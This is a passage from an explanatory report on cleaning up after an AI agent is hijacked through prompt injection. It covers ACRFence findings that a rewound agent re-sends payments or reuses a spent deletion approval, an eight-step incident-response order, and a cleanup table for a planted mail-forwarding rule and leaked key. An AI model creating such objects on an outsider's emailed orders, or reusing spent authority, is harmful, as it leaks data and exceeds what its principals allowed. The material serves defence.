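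A similar division suits business accounts. The most important leftover objects fall into a few kinds, and services usually have a function to delete or revoke each kind. A company can register these functions as undo steps and test them in an afternoon. A model could then draft remedies for the effects the objects have already had, and a person would approve them.

The agent's own memory needs different rules, because one false entry may have led to others. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a program that follows fixed rules. It deletes the entries it has identified as faulty, then quarantines any entry derived from them that still repeats a specific fact, such as a date or a number, that no clean entry supports. Everything else stays active, so the user doesn't lose months of useful notes.

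### Restoring the agent can repeat its actions

Many agent frameworks let a developer rewind an agent to an earlier point and try again. This restores the agent's record of the conversation, but nothing in the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewinding can make matters worse in two ways.

After a restore, the agent may repeat an action. Suppose it pays someone $500, crashes, and restarts from a point before the payment. It doesn't remember paying, so it pays again. Banks and other services normally catch such repeats because ordinary software resends the same request with the same reference number. A language model writes a new request with a new number, which the bank accepts as a second payment. In a simulation, this happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

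Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore authority it has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The agent uses it, and someone then rewinds the agent to the moment before. The agent has the approval again and no record of having used it. In both attempts, a simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine let the agent delete a different customer's data. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused every time.

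The proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a small model compares each new request with that log:

- If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier answer and doesn't send the request again.
- If it differs in substance, such as in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work.
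- If it would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before the call.

Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the design, and they concede that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. Their experiments are also small and use one model. But the underlying problem is common. They found reports of related faults, such as tools running twice, in 12 widely used frameworks. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work with computer-checked rules for how an agent should resume, measurements of five frameworks, and a working repair.

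In the invoice example, rewinding the agent would leave the forwarding rule in place. If the agent then repeated the task, the manager might get two weekly jobs and two summaries every Monday. If the outsider's email was still in her inbox, the agent might read it and create the rule again. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

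### An order of work after a suspected compromise

The steps below follow the usual incident response pattern of containing the damage, removing its cause and then recovering. Dependencies between the leftover objects determine the order of steps within that pattern.

1. Save the evidence. Export the logs, the details of every suspicious object, the agent's memory and the content it read. This comes first because later steps destroy some of it. If data is leaving the company at that moment, copy the object's settings and go straight to step 3.
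2. Stop the agent, including its schedules and any other agent that shares its memory. Otherwise it may recreate objects as fast as people remove them.
3. Switch off the triggers. Disable suspicious rules, jobs and webhooks but don't delete them yet, since a disabled object does no harm and can still serve as evidence.
4. Revoke the grants and tokens that the session created or exposed, unless someone can vouch for them. Allow for access tokens that still work until they expire.
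5. Remove the objects, along with planted entries in the agent's memory and the message that carried the instruction.
6. Replace any secret that the agent copied. Revoke the old key at once if it opens something valuable, but issue the new one only after step 5. A new key sent by email could go straight to the outsider if a forwarding rule is still active.
7. Take a new inventory, and another after each remaining job has run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were using a new message board within two days of the first clean-up.
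8. Deal with what already happened, such as disclosed data, payments and messages to customers. Legal deadlines for reporting a breach may start to run well before this point, so someone should check them on the first day.

Steps 4 and 5 remove the grant before the job that relies on it, which is the reverse of a saga's order. A saga cleans up with the agent's own access, so it has to keep that access until the end. After a compromise, an administrator should cut off the agent's access early and do the cleanup from a separate account.

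### Cleaning up the invoice example

The audit classified the forwarding rule as unexplained, the webhook and the saved key as left over, and the weekly job and its grant as legitimate.

| Object | What to do | What a rollback can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly job | Pause it, check its instructions and recipients, and restart it | Nothing, if it sent summaries only to the manager |
| OAuth grant | Keep it if it only reads the accounting system and only the job uses it | Nothing, if the job was its only user |
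| Test webhook | Delete it | Messages that already went to the test address |
| Access key in a note | Delete the text and any older versions of the note, issue a new key and revoke the old one | Anything someone did with the key |
| Forwarding rule | Disable it, save its details and delete it | Every invoice it forwarded |

If nobody can verify the grant, the company should revoke it and have the manager approve a new one. Approving it takes a minute, and she loses at most one Monday summary.

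The key needs more care than the table shows, because revoking it may not end access that someone has already obtained with it. The accounting system's log should show which addresses used the key. Legitimate programs that use the old key will stop working until someone gives them the new one.

The company can use its mail log to identify which invoices were forwarded outside the company. An outsider who knows a supplier's name, the amount due and the usual layout can send a convincing invoice with a different bank account. The most useful compensating action is therefore to warn the people who pay those invoices and ask them to confirm any change of bank details by phone. This makes a fraudulent payment less likely, but it does not undo the disclosure of the invoices.

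### Acting at once or watching first

An investigator who finds one planted object may want to leave it active for a while. Removing it could alert the attacker, who might then use another object that nobody has found. Watching it could reveal who the attacker is, what they want and which other accounts they control.

Leaving a forwarding rule in place to watch it is rarely worthwhile. The rule already contains the destination address, so the investigator would learn little from seeing it send more mail. If 40 invoices arrive each day, three days of watching would give the outsider another 120. The case for waiting is a little stronger with an agent that takes new orders by email, as in AgentForger, because each order shows what the outsider is after, but the agent also carries out those orders.

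Briefly delaying removal to find every suspicious object is different from leaving the objects active to watch the outsider. If an administrator removes them one at a time over several days, the outsider has time to react. Taking an hour to do a full inventory and then disabling them all together leaves much less time to react and adds only an hour of exposure. An object that is sending out payroll files should be disabled immediately, before the inventory is finished.

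If the accounting system logs failed sign-ins, an attempt to use the key after it has been revoked will show that someone had copied it, and perhaps where they connected from. This gives the investigator some of the information that leaving the key active and watching its use would have provided, without giving the outsider access.

### Automatic or human-approved rollback

Software can disable a rule within seconds at any hour, while a person may take days. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that checking and approving rollback requests could take a lot of labour, especially if hijackings become common. It also warns of moral hazard, because people who deploy agents have less reason to supervise them if somebody else bears the cost of cleaning up.

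Automatic rollback can remove legitimate automations. Software that deleted everything flagged by the detector in the audit example would destroy about 28 legitimate rules and jobs to remove two planted ones. An outsider who learned what triggers the detector could also set it off deliberately to disable a company's useful automations.

The reversibility classes also apply to undo steps, because someone may want to reverse those too. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent take a restorable action and then report it, but requiring a person's approval when recovery is difficult, including for changes to access and credentials. By that standard, software could pause a mail rule without approval, since the manager can turn it back on. Deleting the rule would need approval unless the software had saved a full copy. Revoking a grant would also need approval, because the user may be the only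 one who can restore it, and several jobs may stop in the meantime.

If software paused all 28 harmless objects, some people would miss reports or customer requests. A company could limit automatic pausing to new objects that send data to outside addresses it hasn't approved, and notify the owner straight away. In the invoice example, this would have stopped the forwarding rule without affecting the Monday summary. The manager could then have said whether she recognised the address.
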